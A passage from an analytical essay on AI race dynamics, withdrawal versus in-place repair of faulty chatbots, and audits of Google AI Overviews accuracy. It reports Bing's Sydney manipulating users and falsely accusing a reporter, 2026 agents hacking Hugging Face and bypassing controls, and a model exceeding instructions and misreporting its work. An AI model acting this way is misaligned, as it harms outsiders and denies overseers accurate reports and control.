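More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when teams know how capable they are. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one needs only enough speed to stay ahead. It can be careful if its lead is large, but it must cut its safety to almost nothing if the other team is close. The probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. It's also 67% if each team knows only its own capability, since a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

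This resembles Google's position in one respect. Google had led the field for years and may have thought it had time, until ChatGPT showed how close a competitor was. But the launch revealed more about demand than about technology. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. In the model, all the teams know from the start what the prize is worth, so none can discover, as Google did, that a prize it had not pursued was very valuable.

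### What keeps standards up

Pharmaceutical companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by testing their drugs less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use this example in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to examine when competition lowers safety. They argue that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause, which limits how far competition can lower safety.

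Customers can penalize a dangerous product only if they know how safe it is. If they do, they will avoid it or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. Askell and colleagues expected this to work poorly for AI, since users would struggle to judge complex systems and much of the harm would fall on other people. They also found little regulation aimed at AI and uncertainty about how existing law would apply. Under those conditions, competition lowers safety when releasing a product first is valuable and careful development takes longer.

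Arriving first may not be so valuable. A later company can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want, and some studies suggest that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. Google had one of these advantages because it saw the public forgive ChatGPT's errors before it released its own chatbot. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Schillace makes a far stronger assumption in his email. Managers' beliefs about the value of being first may affect a release more than the actual value does.

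They also warn against treating every company as if it cared only about profit, partly because the assumption can become self-fulfilling. The two reviewers who tried and failed to stop Bard are a small example of people acting on other motives.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for rivals to cooperate when all of them would prefer a safer race. Each company trusts the others, gains a lot if all cooperate, loses little if it alone is careful, gains little if it alone stops cooperating, and loses a lot if they all stop. Google and Microsoft met few of these conditions in early 2023. Both thought they could lose heavily by being careful alone, and neither had much reason to expect restraint from the other.

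### When rivals can respond to each other

The 2013 model lets each team choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

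The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety does. Which can last depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises the disaster risk of racing from the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag during which a firm has a new model internally but its rival can't see it.

| Effective hazard | Can pacing last? | With a lag before release |
|---|---|---|
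| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No | No |
| From there to (1 − g)α | Yes, but so can racing | Only if the lag is short enough |
| Above (1 − g)α | Yes, and permanent racing cannot | Yes, however long the lag |

Two firms can both gain by slowing down together even when either would lose money by slowing down alone. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and one example has a hazard of 0.9, between them. In that example, a firm that slows down briefly while its rival races on ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

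The lag matters because firms hold back partly for fear that the other will respond. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices, where L is the length of the lag. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed, and the rival's response comes too late to remove it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance through an outside evaluator. (In the model, however, racing remains a possible outcome at any lag when both firms choose their strategies in advance.)

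This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases danger. The results differ because a firm that chooses once can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up, while a firm in a continuing contest can also use it to check that its rival is still holding back.

Between 2020 and 2022, the large companies showed something like mutual restraint. They had capable chatbots internally but released little to the public. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT with so little notice that its own board learned of it from Twitter, and Google could respond only after the public had adopted it. The model fits this surprise well. But there is no sign that Google's earlier caution depended on OpenAI's, so it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI broke a tacit agreement.

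Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from the wish to win. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. In the model, this gap has two causes. The companies compete for commercial leadership, and each counts only its own share of the shared danger. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the competition accounts for 65%.

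These numbers are illustrative, and the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project's forecasters. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value would produce that share. That value therefore includes any effect that the other forces in the model don't account for. His finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule depends less on the exact figures. When one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, which matches the fear that Google's managers seem to have had.

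### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 people, playing in pairs, behave in such a race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the same game to language models, calculates that a race lasts nine rounds on average.

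Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of losing everything at the end. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who chose unsafe development a third of the time therefore had a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People in the 90% group made unsafe choices about as often as those in the 60% group, and a player's general taste for risk did not predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled after their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful and those who fell behind less so, but the effect of position was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions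 of the analysis.

That fits Google's change of course, which came just after a rival's move, while the danger of embarrassment had stayed much the same. But the researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. The players were also individuals with small stakes, whereas Google decided through executives, reviewers and product teams. And the players could see only that an opponent had taken a risk, while Google could also see that OpenAI had been richly rewarded for taking one.

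### Embarrassment is a different kind of risk

In most of these models, going faster means building the system less safely. Google, however, already had a chatbot and had to decide whether to release it. The release-timing model of Landolt and colleagues is closer to Google's situation because it weighs the benefits of a delay against its opportunity cost. But it includes a single laboratory with no competitors, so nothing in it can suddenly raise that cost.

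*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) contains the closest formal match to embarrassment. It builds on the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), in which taking safety precautions slows developers down and reduces their payoff. In each round, the developers share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. With some probability, people find out that a developer has ignored safety, nobody adopts its product, and it gets nothing.

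Suppose a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival. It gets 60% of the benefit if nobody finds out, compared with 50% if it had been careful too. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, carelessness pays in that round if

0.6 × (1 − p) > 0.5

which means p must be below about 17%. A modest chance of exposure is enough to keep such a developer careful, and Google's managers seem to have reasoned in much this way before ChatGPT.

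ChatGPT contradicted the assumption that exposure leads to rejection. Its errors were public from the first day, so p was effectively 1, and people adopted it anyway. If an exposed developer keeps a fraction f of its benefit, carelessness is still the better strategy when exposure is certain, as long as 0.6f is more than 0.5, or f is above about 83%. ChatGPT's growth was evidence that f could be very high. It was still uncertain how far this applied to an incumbent, and Alphabet's $100 billion loss was a reason for doubt.

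Google's case also differs from these models because Google could correct its advertisement and carry on, while a catastrophe in the models ends the race for everyone. Being able to try again makes a risky launch more attractive, and can make it more reasonable if the errors do no lasting harm to users. None of the models includes such harm when it falls on people outside the race. Gan's common rule, for example, serves the companies' joint interests and leaves out what the public would lose.

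Fear of a shared disaster can hold rivals back because each would suffer from the other's recklessness. They have much less reason to cooperate to avoid embarrassment. Rivals share some of the damage from a scandal, since it may make people distrust similar products, as experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest, but Microsoft's shares rose on the day Bard made its error about the telescope.

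## How withdrawing a faulty product gave way to repairing it in use

Microsoft's chatbot had also made errors at its launch, but people took longer to notice them. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot that ran on a model from OpenAI. In the demonstration, Bing gave a clothing company's quarterly operating margin as 20.7%. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the adjusted figure in the company's earnings report was 19.4%. CNN found that Bing cited sources for information they did not contain. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes "during this preview period" and needed feedback to improve the models.

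Repair in place means correcting a faulty product while it stays available. Microsoft took this approach with Bing when its chatbot misread a company's accounts, and kept to it when the chatbot behaved much more strangely. Microsoft had taken an earlier chatbot, Tay, offline within a day of its launch.

### A complaint from India

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after he compared it to a robot called Sofia. When he threatened to report the chatbot, it allegedly replied that nobody would believe him and that he was "alone and powerless". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled those Bing's users saw three months later.

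Microsoft confirmed in February 2023 that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, and said the Indian tests had helped its work. It had not disclosed the tests at first, which Semafor thought fell short of Microsoft's own principle of transparency. Gary Marcus, who had also criticised Galactica, concluded that Microsoft had known how badly the chatbot could behave and launched it anyway. The forum thread does not fully support that conclusion, because Gupta's complaint may never have reached the engineers. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to the thread, observed that the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on.

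Microsoft may also have skipped a review. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which, according to Microsoft, reviewed the most capable models before their first release. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. It is unknown whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an older model.

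A reviewer's power to veto a release lowers the error rate a company accepts only if the company waits for the review. Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the Indian test, according to a book excerpt summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later testified about the test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

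OpenAI gave Microsoft a further warning early in 2023, according to The Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* reports that OpenAI advised against adding GPT-4 to Bing without more training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* adds that OpenAI had told Microsoft users might get odd responses. Microsoft declined to comment. The sources were anonymous, and people are more likely to mention a warning that came true than one that didn't. It is also surprising that OpenAI urged patience, since it had prepared ChatGPT's launch in about two weeks.

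### Two hours with Sydney

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, at first liked the new Bing so much that it replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week after the launch, he spent two hours talking to its chatbot. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes asking the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress. It replied that such a self would want to be free of its rules, and listed hacking and spreading misinformation among the things it might do. When it added engineering a deadly virus to the list, a filter deleted the message.

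After about an hour the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose, and insisted that he was unhappily married. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice with links, then went back to saying it loved him. He conceded that he had deliberately pushed it and that most people would use it for simpler things, but he decided that it was "not ready for human contact".

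Other testers had run into the same behaviour with less effort. *AI #1*, a newsletter from that month, collected examples, including one in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 to someone who had asked where a film was showing. Bing also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and falsely claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, reported that 71% of the feedback on Bing's answers was a thumbs up. Microsoft had also found that conversations of 15 or more questions could go wrong. It explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. The company argued that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab", and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in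 the lab".

Scott may have been right about the lab, but Gupta had reported the behaviour from a public test three months earlier. Learning from the public requires someone to read the complaints and have the authority to delay a launch. It seems that either nobody at Microsoft read Gupta's report or whoever read it could not delay the launch.

### Limits on conversation length

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, a turn being one question and one reply. Bing also began declining to discuss its feelings or Sydney. Microsoft then loosened the limit in stages:

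| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About five days later | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

A limit on conversation length can prevent many failures while affecting few users if the failures are concentrated in a few long conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations run long and 10% of those go wrong, compared with 0.1% of short ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, the 100 long ones produce ten failures and the 9,900 short ones produce about ten more. Cutting off the long ones halves the failures and affects 1% of conversations. These figures are invented, but Microsoft reasoned similarly, noting that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns.

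Many users were unhappy and asked for longer conversations, which Microsoft promised to bring back "responsibly", according to a later company post. The post described the original problem as "a handful of cases". Search Engine Land reported that Altman, meanwhile, was calling AI tools "somewhat broken".

By mid-March the limit was already above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. The June figures come from Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*. Either Microsoft had made long conversations safer by improving the model, or it had decided to accept more failures. It published no failure rate for either date, so outsiders couldn't tell which. This is a general weakness of repairing a product in use, because a company can announce a fix without saying how often the problem still happens.

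Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed protections that worked fairly well in ChatGPT, and disingenuous that the company described Bing's failures as a matter of tone. He had a point about tone, because the murder accusation was factually false.

### More visitors despite the bad press

The story made the front page of The New York Times, but visits to Bing's pages rose 15.8% between 7 February and 20 March, while visits to Google's fell by nearly 1%, according to Sriram and Mehta in *OpenAI tech gives Microsoft’s Bing a boost in search battle with Google*. Downloads of the Bing app rose eightfold.

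The chatbot does not explain all of this growth. Similarweb, which supplied the figures for visits, also found that Bing's traffic was 9% higher in February 2023 than a year before, but it had grown by 8.6% in the year to February 2022, before the chatbot existed. Growth was faster in the latest week of its data, at 15.4%. We can't know how many visitors Bing would have attracted if the chatbot had behaved better, but the scandal plainly did not drive people away. The Verge described the reaction in a headline that called Bing an emotionally manipulative liar and added, "and people love it".

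In May 2023 Microsoft dropped the waiting list. It reported that Bing had more than 100 million daily users, including people who only searched, and that users had held over half a billion chats in 90 days. It also said that "innovating and learning in the open is part of a responsible approach". Peter Lee had argued something similar at the end of his 2016 apology for Tay, but Microsoft had already withdrawn that chatbot.

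### Why Bing stayed and Tay did not

Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalysing event for Microsoft, and that the company had to solve the problems behind it to avoid repeating similar mistakes. Bing's behaviour suggests that Microsoft had solved only some of them. The company responded differently to Bing than to Tay for technical as well as commercial reasons.

Tay learned from its users, so leaving it online gave trolls more time to make it worse. Bing's problems built up within one conversation, and clearing that conversation kept them from carrying over to the next user. Tay also posted its abuse on Twitter, where anyone could see it. Each of Bing's replies went to one person who had joined a waiting list to try an unfinished product, although screenshots did spread. A simple limit on conversation length could therefore help Bing even though it could not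 have helped Tay.

Microsoft also had far more to gain from Bing than from Tay. Sriram and Mehta put the search market at over $120 billion, so each percentage point was worth over $1.2 billion. Gil Luria, the analyst who had blamed Bard's mistake on Google's haste, told them that converting even 1% or 2% of Google's users would make a real difference to Bing. Tay was not part of any such business. In the launch rule, G and W were both much larger for Bing, and ChatGPT's reception had given Microsoft reason to think that k was smaller.

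Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI whom *AI #1* quotes, took Microsoft's refusal to shut Bing down as a sign of intense pressure from the top. That is plausible, given that Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI. But the technical differences would have favoured a limit over a shutdown even without that pressure, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of it.

### Six later failures

Bing's treatment became common, though companies did still withdraw things:

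| Failure | Response | Time to response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024: Google's Gemini draws historical figures, including Nazi-era German soldiers, as people of the wrong race | Google pauses all images of people and restores them from August, to paying users first | About three weeks after launch, within days of the outcry |
| May 2024: Google's AI Overviews recommend glue on pizza and eating rocks | The feature stays; Google makes more than a dozen changes | About two weeks after the US launch |
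| January 2025: Apple's summaries of news alerts turn headlines into false reports | Apple suspends summaries for news and entertainment apps | About five weeks after the BBC complained |
| April 2025: a GPT-4o update flatters users and endorses bad ideas | OpenAI restores the previous version | Three days |
| July 2025: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praises Hitler on X | xAI deletes posts, halts text replies for a time and removes the instructions it blames | About 16 hours |
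| January 2026: Grok produces sexualised images of real people, including children | X limits the tool to paying users, then blocks such edits of real people for everyone | About two weeks, then three |

Google, Apple and OpenAI kept their products in use. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, Apple's phones continued to deliver news alerts, and OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to a slightly older model. Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, took Tay and the Galactica demo offline entirely.

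Apple first tried to fix its news summaries without withdrawing them. In December 2024 the BBC had complained about an alert under its name which falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple promised in early January to label the summaries more clearly, but suspended them about ten days later. A label would have done little for the BBC, since readers could still have taken the false headline for the BBC's own. When Apple brought the news summaries back later in 2025, it let users choose whether to turn them on and warned that they might change a headline's meaning.

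xAI's explanation in July 2025 resembled Microsoft's in 2023. The company said that new instructions had made Grok reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. It presented its next model, Grok 4, the day after the worst of the posts.

### What still gets a feature withdrawn

The companies' responses did not match the severity of the harm. The sexualised images harmed real people, some of them children, yet X took about two weeks to restrict the tool and at first left it open to anyone who paid. Google turned off Gemini's pictures of people for six months over images that were insulting and historically absurd but did much less damage. It kept AI Overviews running even though the advice to eat rocks could make somebody ill.

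Visibility can't explain why the companies responded so differently either, because all six failures were highly visible. It probably explains why they responded at all. Companies may also have quietly withdrawn other features before a screenshot spread, and a list of famous failures would miss those.

Political pressure could explain several cases. Gemini's pictures angered American conservatives, who accused Google of bias against white people, and its images of Nazi soldiers offended many other people. Apple was misquoting a national broadcaster. X tightened its rules on images after regulators in several countries opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. But OpenAI acted on its flattering chatbot within three days without pressure from any government.

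OpenAI had an easy alternative, which was to restore the old version. A small extension of the launch rule shows why this matters. Let H be what the errors cost the company per day, and V what the feature is worth to it per day, including the customers it would otherwise lose to rivals. The company withdraws the feature if

H > V

For a new version of an existing product, the company loses only the difference between the two versions:

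H > V(new) − V(old)

Suppose that a chatbot is worth $5 million a day, and an update raises that to $5.1 million but introduces errors that cost $1 million a day. Compared with keeping the update, shutting the chatbot down would lose the company $4.1 million a day, while restoring the old version would gain it $900,000 a day, so the errors justify a rollback but not a withdrawal.

The rule also favours withdrawing a small part of a product. Pictures of people were one feature of Gemini, and news was one category of the alerts that Apple's software summarised, so V was low and H was high in both cases. Google could easily have switched off AI Overviews and gone back to ordinary search results, but it would have been retreating from generated answers while rivals offered them. Ease of reversal therefore seems to matter mostly through what the company would lose by reversing.

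This account fits the six cases better than severity does, but the comparison is unfair because V can't be observed, so one can always suppose it was high when a company kept a feature. Grok is also harder to explain this way. Musk had promoted the chatbot as less restrained than its rivals, so xAI may have put a lower value on H than Google would have for the same posts. H also includes only the company's own losses. The harm to a woman whose photograph Grok undressed entered xAI's calculation only through bad publicity and the threat of penalties.

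Companies are more careful with releases they can't reverse. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it planned to make public, the second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. In a statement quoted by Samaa TV, Altman said the company needed more safety tests because once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". OpenAI had released ChatGPT with far less hesitation, knowing it could change or remove the product the next day.

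### When the failure is an action

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, working as agents, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also hacked outside companies (MacRumors, 2026).

OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had not asked for the agents' help or accepted any disclaimer. Labels such as "preview" had helped to excuse Bing because its users chose to try it, but they do not excuse an agent that enters a company's systems uninvited.

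OpenAI's response included some withdrawal. The company said it deactivated the unreleased model and paused certain training for two weeks while it isolated its test systems and expanded its monitoring. It said it also strengthened its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. OpenAI argued that the test conditions were partly at fault. The safeguards it uses in public products had been off, and later testing led it to believe that they would have prevented the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If that is right, the incident is weak evidence against the public version of Sol. It is still evidence about what the model does without those safeguards, and a laboratory that runs models without them while they can reach the internet exposes other people to that behaviour.

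On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over such concerns (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). That month, Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

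OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, with limits on who could use its strongest hacking tools. OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or bypass controls. Fixing faults by replacing the model in this way depends on the new model being better. Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found that it could go beyond users' instructions and report its work inaccurately, according to *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (Kapoor, 2026). By November, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 models.

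An agent that misreports its work is especially hard to repair in use, because the developer relies partly on its reports to find out what went wrong. Even with accurate reports, the developer has to do much more than correct the model. It has to detect the unwanted action, stop the agent, work out everything the agent touched, and then tell the system's owner, who may be the only one able to undo the changes. Delay makes each step harder. An agent that makes one unwanted change an hour will have made 168 by the end of a week, and people may have built on some of them. Some effects can't be undone at all. For example, after a stolen file is deleted from one computer, copies may remain elsewhere.

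The closest equivalent to Bing's five-turn limit is a limit on what an agent can reach. OpenAI isolated its test systems, which was meant to stop models from escaping and entering other companies' systems, according to Fortune. Isolation protects outsiders during tests, though it may make the tests less like real use, and it is harder to apply to a product. Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations because most people needed only a few turns, but a customer who pays for an agent to book flights or manage a website needs it to act on other people's systems. The developer can require approval for risky actions or restrict the agent to certain sites, but each restriction leaves the customer with some of the work they were paying to avoid. Users may press for looser restrictions, as Bing's did within days.

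## Whether products became more accurate or people more tolerant

After 2023, companies kept error-prone products online, and people kept using them. Either people had become more tolerant of errors or the products had become more accurate. Strictly, a norm shift is a rise in the error rate that people tolerate for the same use. Suppose people tolerate a chatbot that is wrong up to 10% of the time. If its error rate falls from 20% to 8%, it becomes acceptable without any change in their standards. Releases and user numbers alone would look the same whether tolerance or accuracy had increased.

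To tell whether products became more accurate or people more tolerant, researchers need to track over time both how often a product is wrong at a given task and how much error its users accept in that task. They have measured error rates much better than tolerance.

### What an audit of AI Overviews found

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, put 55,393 queries to Google over 40 days, from 13 March to 21 April 2026. They took the queries from Google's lists of trending searches in 19 categories. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%, though the rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split each overview into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. That produced verdicts on 98,020 claims:

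| Verdict | Share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around it) |
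| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (another page has 2023) |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported (the rounded figures add up to slightly more). Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts by hand and overturned two, both because the model had overstated the support.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Coachella tickets may well have been on AXS even though no cited page said so. The program also skipped pages on social media and video sites, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Fewer than half the claims in the climate category matched their sources, mostly because Google takes temperatures from live feeds and the cited forecast had often changed by the time the program read it.

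A supported claim can also be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in a championship he had invented. A day later Google listed him first and cited his victory. The audit's method would have rated that claim clearly supported, because it measures whether readers could check an overview against its own sources. The 2.7% of claims that a source contradicts come closest to a rate of falsehood, but in those cases the source may be wrong instead.

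Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If overviews appear as often as in the audit, with the same average of 12.9 claims each, then

5 trillion × 13.7% × 12.9 × 11.0% ≈ 970 billion unsupported claims a year

or about 2.7 billion a day, including about 650 million that a cited page contradicts. The weakest assumption is the 13.7%. Half the queries in the audit were about sport, and trending searches are a poor sample of everything people look up. Nor does anyone read all of these claims.

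### Accuracy rose while support fell

The figure for Google's searches comes from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article. The Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, through Google twice. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% by February 2026, when Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model.

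The Times calculated from the remaining 9% that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which follows only if every search produces an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which matches the result if half of searches produce one. If the share is 13.7%, as in the audit, the total would be about 62 billion a year, or 7 million an hour. All three estimates use the same error rate, but the largest is seven times the smallest.

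Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The first objection seems minor. Webb (2026) replies in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Gemini models score within about three points of the same result on Google's own corrected version. The second objection is fair. The questions are harder than most searches, so the overviews may do better on ordinary ones.

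Oumi also found that the overviews had become harder to check. The share of correct answers that were not fully supported by their sources rose from 37% to 56%. When asked when Bob Marley's house became a museum, Google gave the wrong year and cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave two different years. On the 158 questions with usable overviews from both rounds, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

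By Oumi's count, cited sources supported 67% of claims, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. Oumi's questions were harder, and Oumi checked each claim against the linked passages, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page.

Oumi's two rounds are decent evidence that a product already on the market got better at the same task. But they cover four months, and there is no accuracy figure from the overviews' launch in May 2024 to compare them with.

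People's continued use of Google is weak evidence of how much error they tolerate, because its AI overviews appear whether or not anyone asks for them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38% without making users more satisfied.

### News

Answers about the news have also improved, at least in the one comparison that repeats the same test. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. That figure includes problems other than false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. Gemini did far worse than the others because of its sourcing. The BBC had run an earlier round by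 itself, and among the answers it evaluated, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the new one.

The broadcasters collected those answers in May and June 2025, so the figures describe models that companies have since replaced. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) wanted to repeat the research regularly, according to its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). In July 2026 it was still relying on the 2025 results, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

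Two newer tests are smaller and more favourable. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were mostly accurate and that no chatbot repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports a test by NPR and the rating company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

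### Medicine

The most worrying recent figures concern health. In September 2026, for *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which doctors wrote grading criteria. An answer earns points for each thing it should include and loses points for misleading content. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers key steps and warning signs. Where the doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

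An answer can lose points for failing to mention that the evidence is uncertain, so an accuracy score of 54.2% doesn't mean that 46% of the overviews were wrong. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and in a sample that doctors had also graded, it agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with one another. That supports using it as a grader, but shows that the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. The questions were unusually long for a search engine, with a median of 31 words.

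The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had citations, after correction for the checking program's mistakes. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of its sources recommended. Xu and colleagues had found that sources supported 94.8% of health claims, the best result of any category. Both studies examined health answers from the same product in the same year, but the audit's figure comes from only 74 overviews, on whatever health topics were trending, and the audit used a different checking program.

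Overviews were also more likely to lack citations when the stakes were higher (17.6% for the riskiest questions and 6.4% for the least risky). Citations would not have helped readers much in judging accuracy anyway, because Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well sources supported an overview and how accurate it was.

Children see these answers too. The non-profit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that one answer gave a user in crisis an outdated hotline. Google called many of the prompts "ambiguous and contrived".

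### Why better models still guess

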